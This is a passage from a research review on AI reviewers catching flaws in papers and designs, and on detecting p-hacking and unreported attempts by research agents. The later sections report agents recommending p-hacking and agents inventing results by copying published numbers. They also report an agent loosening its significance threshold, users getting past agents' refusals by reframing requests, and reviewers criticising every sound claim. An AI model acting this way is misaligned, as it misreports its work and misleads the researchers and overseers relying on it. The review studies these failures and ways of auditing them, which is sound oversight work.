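| How many of three strong models solved the pair | Pairs in the benchmark | Valid, among those checked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 290 | 66% |
| One | 229 | 74% |
| Two | 376 | 94% |
| All three | 963 | 93% |

Weighting these rates by the number of pairs in each row gives an estimate of 86% for the whole benchmark, with a 95% interval of 81% to 91%. Validators who rejected a pair usually agreed that the edit changed the method, but saw the change as a reasonable alternative or a trade-off.

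Before they learned the answer, the validators picked the original design in 59% of cases and the tampered one in 35%, and were undecided in the rest. This suggests that people also find many of these flaws difficult to spot, even with the differences highlighted. But the rates aren't a fair measure of human skill, because the sample was unusually hard and the first choice was mainly meant to get validators to read both designs. In 46 of the 73 cases where validators picked the tampered design, they later accepted the flaw as valid. If some of them were deferring to the official answer, the 86% figure is too high.

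The doubtful pairs make models look worse than they are. A reviewer that solved all the valid pairs and guessed on the rest would score only about 90% in both orders, so Opus 5's 77.9% is closer to the maximum than it seems. Removing easy pairs also makes the scores lower than they would be on all the valid pairs the pipeline produced.

Other features of the benchmark raise the scores. Opus 4.6 came up with each flaw, and Claude checkers had to agree that a reader could detect it, so the benchmark probably leaves out flaws that these models don't understand. (A model's preference for its own family's writing shouldn't matter much, since the two versions share nearly all their text.) The source papers also tend to be clearly written, which may make a bad edit easier to spot. Some models may also remember the published design, though the hallucinated memories show that relying on memory can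 mislead them.

Ebadian and colleagues call their accuracies optimistic for real oversight because their task is easier than real review. A real proposal can have several weaknesses that interact, and reviewers have no clean version to help them notice the flaws. Models scored lower when they judged each design on its own, which supports this view. For some choices, a researcher would have to run both experiments to learn which design was better.

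Models do much worse when two proposals differ in many ways at once. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose between proposals for AI safety research and compared the choices with those of experienced researchers. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, and Opus 5 did little better than chance. The researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. The models' scores are uncertain by about ten points either way. The researchers were rating the proposals as a whole, so a model could disagree with them without missing a methodological flaw.

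## How many flaws do AI reviewers find in a finished paper, and how often are they wrong?

A finished paper gives a reviewer more evidence than a design does, because it has results, tables and claims to compare. In the main tests, AI reviewers found between almost none and about 80% of the known errors. They scored best on errors that contradict another line of the same paper. On planted methodological and statistical flaws, which are closer to confounds, four models found between 17% and 60.5%. False alarms are harder to measure and may be the bigger problem. In one test, six models criticised every sound claim they read. The papers in these tests came from human researchers, so the scores may differ for papers by research agents.

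### Errors that contradict another part of the paper

In one of the broadest tests, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) used language models to plant 357 errors in copies of 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors were of four types and ranged from subtle to blatant.

| Type | Subtle example | Blatant example |
|---|---|---|
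| Citations | A slightly misquoted value from another paper | A cited conclusion turned into its opposite |
| Numbers | Abstract and body differ in the second decimal | Percentages that add up to more than 100% |
| Mathematics | A wrong sign on a minor term | An equation with impossible units |
| General | A typo | An abstract that contradicts the body |

A reader can find most of these errors by comparing two passages, redoing a calculation or looking up a source. Each edited copy had up to four errors, one of each type. Twelve AI reviewers wrote reports on the copies, and a panel of three models from different developers decided which errors each report identified.

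GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 81% of the errors in the machine-learning papers and 61% of those in the astrophysics papers. Skepthical, a reviewer the researchers built, found 77% in machine learning and 71% in astrophysics. It uses models from three developers and checks equations with algebra software, numbers with Python code, and citations by reading the cited papers. Two small open models, one of them trained on about 79,000 conference reviews, found less than 3%.

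Even the 81% is weak evidence about confounds, because the benchmark excludes missing controls and inadequate experiments, which usually have no clear answer key. Unequal tuning would count as an error in this benchmark only if the paper described the tuning in two incompatible ways.

For an older benchmark, *PaperAudit-Bench*, Tu, Ma and colleagues (2026) planted more than ten errors in each of 220 conference papers. GPT-5 had the best coverage in a single pass over 46 of these papers, at 51.4%. Across models, explicit inconsistencies and logical flaws in the method were easier to find than subtle overclaiming.

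Newer models still have trouble with overclaiming. *K2-Horizon* (2026) tested 11 models on 200 mathematical papers with 717 known issues. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, found every issue in 92 of the papers. One weakness was in catching text that claims more than the mathematics supports. Such a claim can be consistent with the rest of the paper, so the reviewer has to work out what the evidence supports.

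### Errors in the reasoning or the method

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) planted errors that undermine the main claims of papers from the 2025 ICML conference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each listed a paper's claims and then, for each claim, inserted a conceptual error that undermined it and fitted the surrounding text. The models could edit several passages to keep the paper coherent. The benchmark has 713 paper-error pairs.

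Each reviewer got the PDF and listed up to ten suspicious passages, most serious first. GPT-5's full list included the planted error in 39.1% of cases, its top three passages included it in 19.2%, and its first passage contained it in 9.0%. DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1's full list included the error in 35.2% of cases, and the other three models' lists included it in between 19% and 24%.

These scores are low partly because the researchers removed the easier errors. After a model planted an error, it tried to find it in a fresh session, and the researchers discarded the error if it succeeded. They also dropped errors that the model rated as too easy. Only 7% of GPT-5's errors and 39% of Gemini's survived these checks. So GPT-5's recall of 39.1% applies only to the harder errors that were left, and its recall on all the errors would have been much higher. The errors appear to be real, since human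 researchers accepted 57 of the 58 they checked.

The test closest to catching confounds comes from medicine and the natural sciences. *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) used 200 articles published in 2026 by 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Each doctored article had one planted flaw in its methodology or statistics, chosen to suit its field. Four current models reviewed the articles and detected between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws.

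### Does the flaw change the review?

As with experiment designs, a reviewer can notice a flaw in a paper without letting it affect the verdict. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, measured the effect of flaws on the whole review. They took nearly 150 papers on AI and language processing and had a model produce up to three flawed versions of each. One overstated a finding, for example by turning a correlation into a cause. Another added an unsupported result to a conclusion, and the third weakened a result so that it no longer supported the conclusion. They also made harmless versions, with changes such as British spelling or a different layout.

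Several automatic reviewers then assessed the originals and the altered copies. Dycke and Gurevych compared how many aspects of the research logic each review discussed, how positive its statements were, and what overall score it gave. The flawed papers should have received more critical reviews, but on average the flaws made no significant difference.

This result need not conflict with the high detection rates for contradictions, because the two kinds of test measure different things, even though these flaws were also mismatches between parts of a paper. If a review mentioned the flaw in one sentence and otherwise stayed the same, Zubeldia and colleagues would count it as a detection, but the averages here would barely change. The reviewers here were also older systems, and some of the edits were small. One lowered a consistency score from 0.907 to 0.807, which a reasonable reviewer might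 not penalize.

A review that identifies a flaw can help the author whatever score it gives, but a pipeline that uses only the score will miss the flaw unless the score drops. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) also found that models inflated scores, missed errors and described figures they had not received.

### Errors in real papers

Planted errors may differ from the ones researchers make, so in 2025 Son and colleagues built the SPOT benchmark from real errors. According to Xi and colleagues, SPOT has 91 errors in 83 papers, taken from withdrawn preprints and PubPeer, a website where readers discuss problems in published work. People labelled the errors by hand, which makes the answer key more trustworthy than an author's vague withdrawal note. But hand labelling is slow and expensive, which is one reason later benchmarks went back to planted errors. Real errors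 can also be impossible to detect from the paper alone. Dycke and Gurevych give the example of plagiarised figures, which a reviewer can recognise only by knowing the source.

In one real case, the paper contained enough evidence to reveal the flaw. *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (Varga, 2026) examined a 2021 study of gesture recognition for rescue drones, whose classifier recognised ten gestures with about 99% accuracy. The data came from six people, and the study used 90% of the samples for training and 10% for testing. If it split individual video frames at random, as seems likely, every person appears in both sets, often in nearly identical frames. The test then measures how well the classifier recognises gestures from people in its training data, but a rescue drone has to recognise gestures from strangers.

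Varga gave the PDF to six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3. All six concluded that the training and test data were not independent. They pointed to the almost perfect results for every gesture and to training and test curves that rose together.

This is encouraging, but the models had a lot of help. They were told in the prompt to determine whether the results were free from data leakage, and to look at the evaluation protocol and the curves. Critiques of the study already existed, so one might have been in a model's training data. The experiment also didn't include a sound paper for comparison, so it can't show whether the models would have wrongly reported leakage there too. It does show that models can recognise a leak from published evidence when asked to check for one.

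### Why do the scores differ so much?

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing statements and others by deleting important ones. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30. The table below compares the tests that report recall.

| Test | Planted errors | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine-learning papers | Wrong numbers, mathematics or citations, and contradictions | 2% to 81% |
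| Litvak | Altered or deleted statements in psychology papers | 30% to 71% |
| Hamroun | One methodological or statistical flaw per article | 17% to 60.5% |
| Tu and colleagues, single pass | Many errors of different types per paper | Up to 51% |
| Xi and colleagues | A broken main claim, with easy errors removed | 20% to 39% |

The kind of error probably explains part of the spread. If the paper in the tuning example claims equal tuning but its appendix lists only one learning rate for the baseline, a careful reader can catch the contradiction without knowing anything about experiments. If the paper openly reports the unequal tuning, there is no contradiction to catch, and the reviewer has to judge the experiment's design, which is the skill Tampered ML tests.

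None of these studies planted matched errors of both kinds in the same papers, so nobody knows how much of the gap comes from the kind of error. The benchmarks also differ in how hard their makers tried to defeat the models. Models found nearly all the errors in Litvak's first set, so Litvak replaced it with a harder one. Xi and colleagues went further by removing any error that the planting model could find. Such choices can change the same reviewer's recall score by tens of points.

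The number of guesses matters too. Xi and colleagues allowed ten passages per paper. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort made 512 comments on ten papers, about 51 per paper, and found 71 errors. Claude Opus 4.8 made 227 comments and found 52. Systems that found more errors generally also raised more issues. Litvak did not check whether the other comments were right. Many may be, since the original papers had flaws of their own, but someone using GPT-5.5 would still have to read about 51 comments per paper.

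### Model, prompt and tools

Zubeldia and colleagues varied the model, the prompt and the tools separately, so their results show how much each contributes. The short prompt was one sentence asking for a referee report, and the long one had 978 lines of instructions on what to check and how. Claude Code, a coding agent, let Claude Opus 4.7 run code, read files and download papers. The table shows recall on the machine-learning papers.

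| Reviewer | Short prompt | Long prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 34.4% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.1% | 51.1% |

With the short prompt, the choice of model made a difference of 53 percentage points. The long prompt helped every reviewer on these papers, especially the weakest, but it raised GPT-5.5's recall on the astrophysics papers by less than one point. The instructions don't have to be long to work, since a concise version gave GPT-5.5 a recall of 76% on machine learning and 69% on astrophysics.

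Xi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Liu and Shah in which the prompt also mattered. GPT-4 struggled to find flaws when asked for a general review, but did better when asked to look for errors. A general review also has to cover novelty, clarity and importance, which can leave less room for finding mistakes.

With the short prompt, Claude Code scored lower than the same model without tools. It gained nothing from the tools because it only read the PDF and replied, as the logs from the astrophysics papers show. With the long prompt, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts and found more numerical and mathematical errors than Opus 4.7 did with the same prompt and no tools (by 12 and 16 points, respectively). The tools made no clear difference on the machine-learning papers, which had less to calculate.

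Even with the long prompt, the agent never downloaded a cited paper, though it could have. Skepthical has to read the cited papers, and it found 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with 27% for the next best system. It had no such lead in machine learning, perhaps because the models' training data already covered that literature well. So a required check is more reliable than an optional one, but it only helps if it gives the model information it lacks.

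More reasoning did not reliably help in Litvak's test. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 found 71 errors instead of 66, but GPT-5.4 found 56 instead of 60, and differences this small could be chance. Tools that have only the PDF can do little to catch a confound such as unequal tuning, since the number of attempts is often only in the logs.

### Criticism of sound work

High recall is of little use if the reviewer also gives sound papers harsh verdicts. The four models in Hamroun's study reviewed both the original articles and the doctored ones, and recommended major revision or rejection in 605 of 800 reviews (75.6%). The rate ranged from 17.5% for the most lenient model to 100% for the harshest, whose verdicts therefore can't show which articles are flawed.

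The 75.6% is not a true false-alarm rate, because a reviewer can ask for major revision over unclear writing or missing context, and articles in leading journals sometimes have real methodological flaws. But all four models read the same 200 articles. If one would send back fewer than a fifth of them and another all of them, the verdict depends more on the model than on the article.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, avoided this uncertainty by writing short claims that they knew to be valid or flawed. The claims concerned customer retention, advertising returns and disease prevalence. They asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, for a statistical review of each claim separately. All six criticised every valid claim.

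That is a false-alarm rate of 100%, so the presence of criticism told the reader nothing. The researchers therefore counted how often a model named the specific flaw in a flawed claim:

| Flaw | Six models' rates of naming it |
|---|---|
| A confidence interval that is far too narrow | 95% to 100% |
| An implausibly high correlation | 20% to 97% |
| A p-value lower than the test can produce | 0% to 23% |

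In the first case, the claim gave a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide for a survey of 2,400, when a retention rate near 75% should give an interval about 3.5 points wide. Almost every review pointed this out. Catching the problem with the p-value required more specialised knowledge, and the models usually criticised something else. A benchmark that counted any criticism as a detection would have given every model full marks.

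The study used short business and health claims, so the 100% may not apply to full papers. But it shows why Varga's case needed a sound paper for comparison. General complaints about sample size or missing detail fit almost any paper, so the study also suggests asking a reviewer to name the exact flaw and explain how it could produce the result, which a person or another program can check.

Stricter prompts can make a reviewer more suspicious without making it better at telling valid results from flawed ones. In a second experiment, models had to estimate a number from four sources that disagreed, one of which gave either valid or impossible statistics. Pradhan and Goley told the models to verify the statistics, and even gave them a checklist of the exact tests to apply. They concluded that these instructions produced "blanket skepticism", because models that trusted the impossible statistics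 less also trusted the valid ones less.

The researchers' own numbers are a little more encouraging for some models. They measured a source's influence on a scale where 0 means the model follows the other sources and 1 means it adopts this source's estimate. With the checklist, GPT-5.4 reduced the influence of impossible statistics by 0.22 and of valid ones by only 0.04. The same reductions were 0.39 and 0.18 for Opus 4.5, and 0.45 and 0.30 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the other three models, the influence of impossible statistics stayed level or rose, but the influence of valid ones rose by more. The checklist's effect depended heavily on the model, as did the effect of the strict prompt in SoundnessBench.

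Experts sometimes disagree about whether a flag is false. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), three experts judged whether each of 40 data analyses had a major methodological error. Their agreement was weak, at 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AI reviewer agreed with the majority on 28 of the 40 analyses. Some of the 12 disagreements may be the reviewer's mistakes, but a different group of experts might have agreed with it on others.

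### False flags and flagged papers

Zubeldia and colleagues report much lower false-positive rates, below 10% for most systems, but they measure the share of flags that are false rather than the share of sound papers that get flagged.

The share of flags that are false can differ widely from the share of papers that receive a false flag. With the long prompt, GPT-5.5 raised 69 flags on the 15 unaltered machine-learning papers, and nine of them (13%) were false. If each false flag was in a different paper, nine of the 15 papers (60%) received one. With the short prompt, 12 of 131 flags (9%) were false. The long prompt therefore led to fewer false flags, but a larger share of its flags were false because it led to only about half as many correct ones.

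The rate of false flags also depends on how the flags were checked. A model first removed vague or debatable points from each review. Only clearly false flags then counted as false, and ambiguous ones were listed separately. For general issues, the category closest to methodological criticism, a panel of models judged only 3% of flags to be false. If models tend to agree with criticism of sound work, as Pradhan and Goley's results suggest, the panel may have accepted some false flags as correct.

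Mathematical flags were the least reliable, and 67% of those in the machine-learning papers were false. Skepthical had some of the lowest false-positive rates, 2.8% in astrophysics and 4.0% in machine learning. However, its own mathematics module checked the mathematical flags, which may favour Skepthical because its mathematical flags had already passed the same kind of test.

### How often is a flag right?

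Suppose research agents produce 100 experiments, 20 of which are flawed, and a reviewer has a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 30%. That recall is about the same as the best model's in Hamroun's test. The reviewer flags 12 of the 20 flawed experiments and 24 of the 80 sound ones, so only a third of its flags are correct. It passes the other eight flawed experiments along with 56 sound ones.

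The reviewer is still better than nothing, because its flag doubles the odds that an experiment is flawed, from 1:4 to 12:24, or 1:2. In general, a flag multiplies the odds by the recall divided by the false-alarm rate, here 60/30 = 2. If the reviewer flags everything, both rates are 100%, so a flag doesn't change the odds, however thorough the comments look.

The next table shows what happens if the reviewer improves in one respect only.

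| Reviewer | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Flawed experiments among those passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall 60%, false alarms 30% | 12 | 24 | 33% | 8 of 64 (13%) |
| Recall 90%, false alarms 30% | 18 | 24 | 43% | 2 of 58 (3%) |
| Recall 60%, false alarms 15% | 12 | 12 | 50% | 8 of 76 (11%) |

Halving the false alarms makes a flag more trustworthy than raising recall to 90% does, but raising recall does more to make a pass trustworthy. A laboratory that rejects every flagged experiment should worry most about false alarms, because it would throw away 24 sound results to stop 12 flawed ones. If a flag only leads the agent to run one more control, a false alarm wastes some computing time, and a reviewer with high recall may be worth using even if most of its flags are wrong.

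GPT-5.4's rates in SoundnessBench with the neutral prompt were similar to the assumed rates. If 20% of designs were flawed, about 39% of its flags would be right.

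## Can a reviewer detect missing ablations and unreported attempts?

Missing ablations and unreported attempts don't appear on the page, unlike most of the errors that researchers planted in finished papers, which a careful reader could find. A reviewer can still infer that an ablation is missing, because a claim implies which comparisons it needs. For example, a claim that a new way of cropping images raises accuracy needs a test without the cropping.

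Reading the paper isn't enough to detect attempts that the agent made but didn't report. If one agent reports its only run and another reports the best of 20, their papers can be identical.

### How well do models spot missing ablations?

AblationBench (Abramovich and Chechik) has a planning task and a reviewing task. In the planning task, a model reads each of 83 papers up to the end of the method section and proposes five ablations, which are compared with the ablations the paper reported. In the reviewing task, the model reads each of 350 complete ICLR submissions and proposes two missing ablations, which are compared with those the conference's reviewers requested. Most of the reviewers' requests seem to have been reasonable, since for 41 of 50 sampled papers the researchers added the suggested ablation in their reply or a later version.

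GPT-5.4 did best, with a recall of 45%, a precision of 33% and an F1 of 0.35, averaged over the two tasks. Its score on missing ablations alone was probably lower. On a few papers from the planning task, it had an F1 of 0.43, compared with 0.66 for ten doctoral students. If 0.43 is typical of its planning, the average of 0.35 implies an F1 of about 0.27 for missing ablations.

Sensible proposals missing from the answer key explain little of the low precision, at least in planning. Abramovich and Chechik checked 105 of GPT-5.4's proposals by hand and found that 58 matched the key and only seven others were valuable. Counting those seven as correct would raise precision from 55% to 62%.

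Models were better at proposing to remove a part than to change it. When they proposed a change, they often suggested different hyperparameters instead of a real alternative to the part. In the cropping example, that would mean trying other crop sizes but not another way to choose the crop. GPT-5.4's F1 stayed at 0.35 even when it had tools to search the files and could work in several steps.

The benchmark can't measure how often a model would ask for an unnecessary ablation, because every submission in the reviewing task was missing at least one. Missing ablations are common, though. Of about 22,800 ICLR submissions from 2023 to 2025, 5,960 (26%) had a review that asked for a specific ablation.

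### Missing, or just not found?

A reviewer that reports something as missing may simply have overlooked it. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations*, encountered both this error and its opposite. Their system, ARGUS, audits studies that compare, for example, how emissions changed in a region with a carbon price and in one without. Such a comparison is convincing only if emissions in the two regions would have followed the same trend without the price. ARGUS checks whether a paper supports this and ten other requirements. It searches the paper for passages relevant to each requirement, and GPT-4o judges whether the evidence is adequate. If the search finds nothing, ARGUS returns "unknown".

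The researchers wrote a short invented study that supported all 11 requirements, then planted one flaw at a time. ARGUS caught eight of the 11 flaws. In all three misses, the researchers had deleted the supporting evidence and ARGUS answered "unknown". In a larger set of 33 flaws, it caught 89% of those made by rewriting a section and 45% of those made by deleting one.

When the researchers bypassed the search and gave GPT-4o the empty section directly, it flagged every deletion, so its judgment didn't cause these misses. An "unknown" is also not a pass, and a person who followed up each one would have found the deleted sections.

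On real papers, however, that person would waste a lot of time. ARGUS answered "unknown" on 22 of 55 items across five economics papers, and two human annotators both found relevant evidence for 19 of the 22. On the other 33 items, it rated the risk higher than the annotators did 25 times, mostly because it found only weakly relevant passages and concluded the evidence was missing. A stronger model doesn't necessarily solve this. With Claude Opus 4.8 in place of GPT-4o, ARGUS caught every rewritten flaw but raised a false alarm on the sound version in 18 of 22 comparisons.

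Models can also make criticisms that fit almost any paper instead of identifying the specific problem. Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori (2026) report in *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* that a model asked for a paper's limitations tends to offer generic points, such as dataset bias, or repeat what the paper already admits. They divided the work among several agents, including one that looks for unstated flaws in the method and one that reads related papers. With GPT-4o mini, this raised the system's coverage of known limitations, taken from NeurIPS papers and their reviews, from 49% to 65%.

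Part of that gain may not apply to new papers, because the related papers included later ones that cite the paper under review. The coverage figures also depend on how the judge matches the lists. The small model Llama 3 8B, working alone, covered 62% of the limitations when the judge compared them in pairs, but only 21% when it compared the two lists whole. Al Azher and colleagues did not penalise wrong or vague points, so a long list of generic complaints could score well.

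### The arithmetic of unreported attempts

Ten independent tests of a useless method at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive, and twenty have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20).

If the paper reports all twenty tests, a reviewer can easily correct for them. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, here lowering it from 0.05 to 0.0025, which brings the chance of any false positive back to just under 5%. But a reviewer can't apply it without knowing how many tests there were. If the paper reports only a p-value of 0.01, a single planned test would do at least that well by chance 1 time in 100, but the best of twenty would do so 18% of the time. Tests that reuse the same data usually overlap, which lowers these percentages, though rarely to the level of a single test.

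Human researchers also leave out attempts. *Critical Values Robust to P-hacking* (2020) cites a survey of psychologists at major US universities in which 63% admitted to not reporting all the outcomes they had measured. These omissions can show up in the distribution of p-values across a whole literature, but that doesn't help someone reviewing one paper.

Researchers can measure the effect of unreported attempts directly by giving agents data that contain no real effects. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gave such data to four frontier agents and asked each for one compelling, defensible finding. The agents reported a significant result in 54% to 98% of runs, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. A single test chosen in advance would be significant 5% of the time. To reach 54% by chance, an agent would have to pick the best of about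 15 independent tests, and to reach 98%, the best of about 76.

The prompt encouraged a search, so these rates may be higher than for an ordinary request. The agents sometimes corrected for multiple tests, but this wasn't enough, because they had chosen which analyses to count after looking at the data.

### An auditor that reads one analysis at a time

Even a full record of an analysis may not show that someone selected it from many. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had AI analysts test one hypothesis on each of three datasets, in nearly 5,000 runs. Twenty-nine teams of human analysts had already used one of the datasets to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, and 20 found significant evidence of bias while nine did not. The other two datasets were about AI assistance for programmers and about television news and political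 views.

The AI analysts disagreed as well. On the television question, some analyses that looked sound found a positive effect and others a negative one. They differed in which variables they controlled for, how they pooled the years and which type of regression they used. The conclusions also depended on the prompt. Analysts strongly encouraged to look for support endorsed the hypothesis more often than those told it was implausible, with a gap of 34 to 66 percentage points depending on the dataset.

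An AI auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the full transcript of each run, including the code and intermediate results. It passed 67% of the runs. The rejection rate depended on the instructions to the analyst:

| Instruction to the analyst | Runs the auditor rejected |
|---|---|
| The hypothesis is implausible | 21% |
| Neutral | 23% |
| The hypothesis is plausible | 22% |
| Look for support within conventional practice | 53% |
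| Search for support in the manner of p-hacking | 57% |

The auditor rejected 57% of the runs whose prompt openly encouraged p-hacking and 23% of the neutral runs. These would be its recall and false-alarm rate as a p-hacking detector, but its task was to screen for invalid work, such as invented results or an estimate of the wrong quantity, and the neutral runs it rejected may have deserved rejection. Among the runs it approved, the instructions still affected the conclusions.

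Many of those runs may contain no error for an auditor to find, since each set of choices is defensible by itself. If a researcher runs 30 analysts and publishes the most favourable result, all 30 transcripts can be sound, because the selection happens outside them. Bertran and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the prompts and results from many analyses alongside the main one.

However, close agreement among AI analysts would not prove that they are right. *AI “Errors”* (2026) used AI models to repeat an experiment that 164 human teams had done. The models agreed more closely than the human teams because they used a much smaller range of methods, but on complex tasks their estimates were consistently shifted from the human ones.

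### When do agents refuse to p-hack?

In *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale*, Meta researchers Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that the company's staff use in their everyday work to interpret A/B tests. These tests compare how randomly chosen groups of users respond to two versions of a product. In a number of sessions, the agent recommended p-hacking techniques, such as dropping the days with unfavourable results.

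Sometimes the staff asked for this. One asked whether the new version had a significant result in any seven-day period. A 28-day test has 22 such periods, so checking them all amounts to running 22 overlapping tests. Another said the result would be significant without one date, and asked the agent to look for valid reasons to remove that date.

The agent chooses which analyses to run, and conventional software calculates every number in its reports. The numbers can therefore be accurate while the choice of days makes the conclusion misleading, and checking the calculations would not reveal this.

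Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or periods, and for exclusions or test extensions made after the results were known. Meta allows free exploration when the aim is to find a bug, but expects decisions about launching a product to follow criteria fixed in advance. Daley and colleagues don't report how many cases the audit catches or misses.

*Do Claude Code and Codex p-Hack?* (Asher, Malzahn and colleagues, 2026) examined whether coding agents would go along with such requests. The agents refused some requests to p-hack, but Daley and colleagues note that users could get around the refusals by reframing the request. The Meta employee did something similar by asking for valid reasons to drop a date. An agent's refusal of a blunt request is therefore weak evidence that it won't p-hack when the request sounds respectable.

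Other tests of respectable-sounding requests gave mixed results. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) told agents to choose, from several defensible approaches, the result closest to the hypothesis. The estimates barely changed. The share of estimates that were significant and negative rose from 19% to 26% for Claude Code and from 23% to 25% for Codex, with overlapping margins of error. But Claude Code changed its verdicts on the hypothesis, mostly where its plan had not specified what result would count as support. In one run, it loosened its threshold to accept a p-value of 0.10.

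In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), agents tried to reproduce published results, and some prompts encouraged them to look for the specification closest to the original. With these prompts, both Claude Code and Codex used numbers from the published paper to fill in results for analyses they had correctly judged impossible to complete. Their overall accuracy stayed level or rose, so the problem was not visible in the score.

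### Fixing the plan in advance

The traditional remedy for p-hacking is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypothesis and analysis plan before they collect data. A reviewer can then compare the paper with the plan and see which planned outcomes went unreported. A research agent can do something similar by freezing the description of its method before it runs the experiment.

Preregistration works only if nobody has seen the results before filing the plan. *Screening p-Hackers* (2021) points out that it does not protect studies of existing public data, because the researchers may already have examined the data. Agents make the problem worse because they can try dozens of analyses in an afternoon. A timestamp proves that the plan was filed before the published analysis, but it doesn't rule out earlier, unreported attempts.

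The plan also has to specify what result would count as support, or the agent can follow it and still choose its verdict afterwards, as Claude Code did. An agent can also depart from the plan without disclosing it, as Yu and colleagues found in their audit of attempted reproductions. And if the plan allows 20 learning rates for the new method and only one for the baseline, an agent that follows it will produce the confound.

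### Logging every attempt

A reviewer can count the attempts in a complete log and use that number in the Bonferroni correction. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) combines such a log with a final test on data that the search did not use. The agents search for better ways to combine economic forecasts, and the final test shows whether the improvement holds up on new data. The final test also addresses the post-hoc selection that Luo and colleagues found in agent systems, as long as the final scores don't influence which method the agent reports. If the agent sees a disappointing score and resumes the search, the reserved data become one more test set to select on.

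To reveal unreported attempts, a log has to cover what the agent left out as well as what it reported. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), research agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to their source files. Such a ledger can expose an invented number, but by itself it doesn't reveal a failed run that no paper mentions. Even a complete log misses attempts made before logging began or on another system.

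### Testing on a model that doesn't exist yet

Some studies use a language model to take measurements, for example by classifying thousands of texts. Ordinary preregistration gives these studies little protection against p-hacking, because a researcher can try many prompts on an available model, find one that gives the desired answer and then preregister it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) suggests committing to a model that nobody can use yet. The researcher develops the prompt on current models, preregisters it with a rule for which future models qualify, and runs the final analysis on the first qualifying model to come out.

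They tested this on two questions with known answers. In one, models had to identify which peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, when presumably none were. In the other, models compared people's food intake on two consecutive days, and the second day had fewer calories about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models and counted a hack as successful if it moved the result at least three percentage points in the desired direction. About 74% of successful hacks on the first question and 73% on the second failed on the next model.

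Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They preregistered the experiment in March 2026, and the first qualifying model was Grok 4.20. Six of the seven combinations that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

Some of the original hacks may have been luck rather than clever prompting. The food question used 100 comparisons, and a model guessing at random would reach the three-point threshold about 31% of the time. The protocol is still useful because a fresh test also guards against luck, but the 73% may overstate how well changing the model defeats a deliberate hack.

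About a quarter of the hacks still worked on the next model, and a bias common to all current models would probably persist too. A researcher could also preregister several prompts separately and publish only the one that succeeds, and reviewers would notice only if they searched the registry for the others. The method works only for studies where a language model produces the data, so it would not help with an agent that trains image classifiers on a fixed dataset.

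### Replaying the agent

Gunsilius and colleagues can detect selection without a record of the attempts. After an agent has chosen an analysis, they reset the agent and rerun it with the same prompt on many random subsamples of the data. They also run the original analysis on each subsample to see where it gives a favourable result. If the agent chooses that analysis more often on the favourable subsamples, its choice depends on the result.

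The selection multiplier measures the strength of this dependence. It is the rate at which the agent chooses the analysis on favourable subsamples, divided by the rate at which it chooses the analysis overall. By Bayes' rule, the corrected p-value is the reported p-value times the multiplier. If the agent reports p = 0.03 and the multiplier is 2, the corrected value is 0.06, which is no longer significant. In simulations, the correction brought the false-positive rate close to the intended 5%.

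The replays can also contradict an agent's account of its own work. In a reanalysis of data on immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search but chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. On data from a well-known minimum-wage study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis, so it needed little or no correction.

The method requires many extra runs, and the agent has to behave consistently enough for its choices to be predictable. It also assumes that the researcher wrote the prompt without seeing any results. If the researcher tries ten prompts and keeps the one that gives the best answer, replaying the agent with that prompt won't reveal the other nine.

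## What changes when the reviewer can read the code and logs or rerun the experiment?

AI reviewers catch far more misreported results when they have the code and logs than when they have only the paper. In the most favourable test, they caught nearly all of them. There is much less evidence on confounds, because most of the errors in these tests are false statements about what the agent did, which reviewers can refute using the agent's files. A confounded experiment can have accurate logs and a truthful paper, and anyone who reruns it will get the same numbers.

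### The same projects with and without logs

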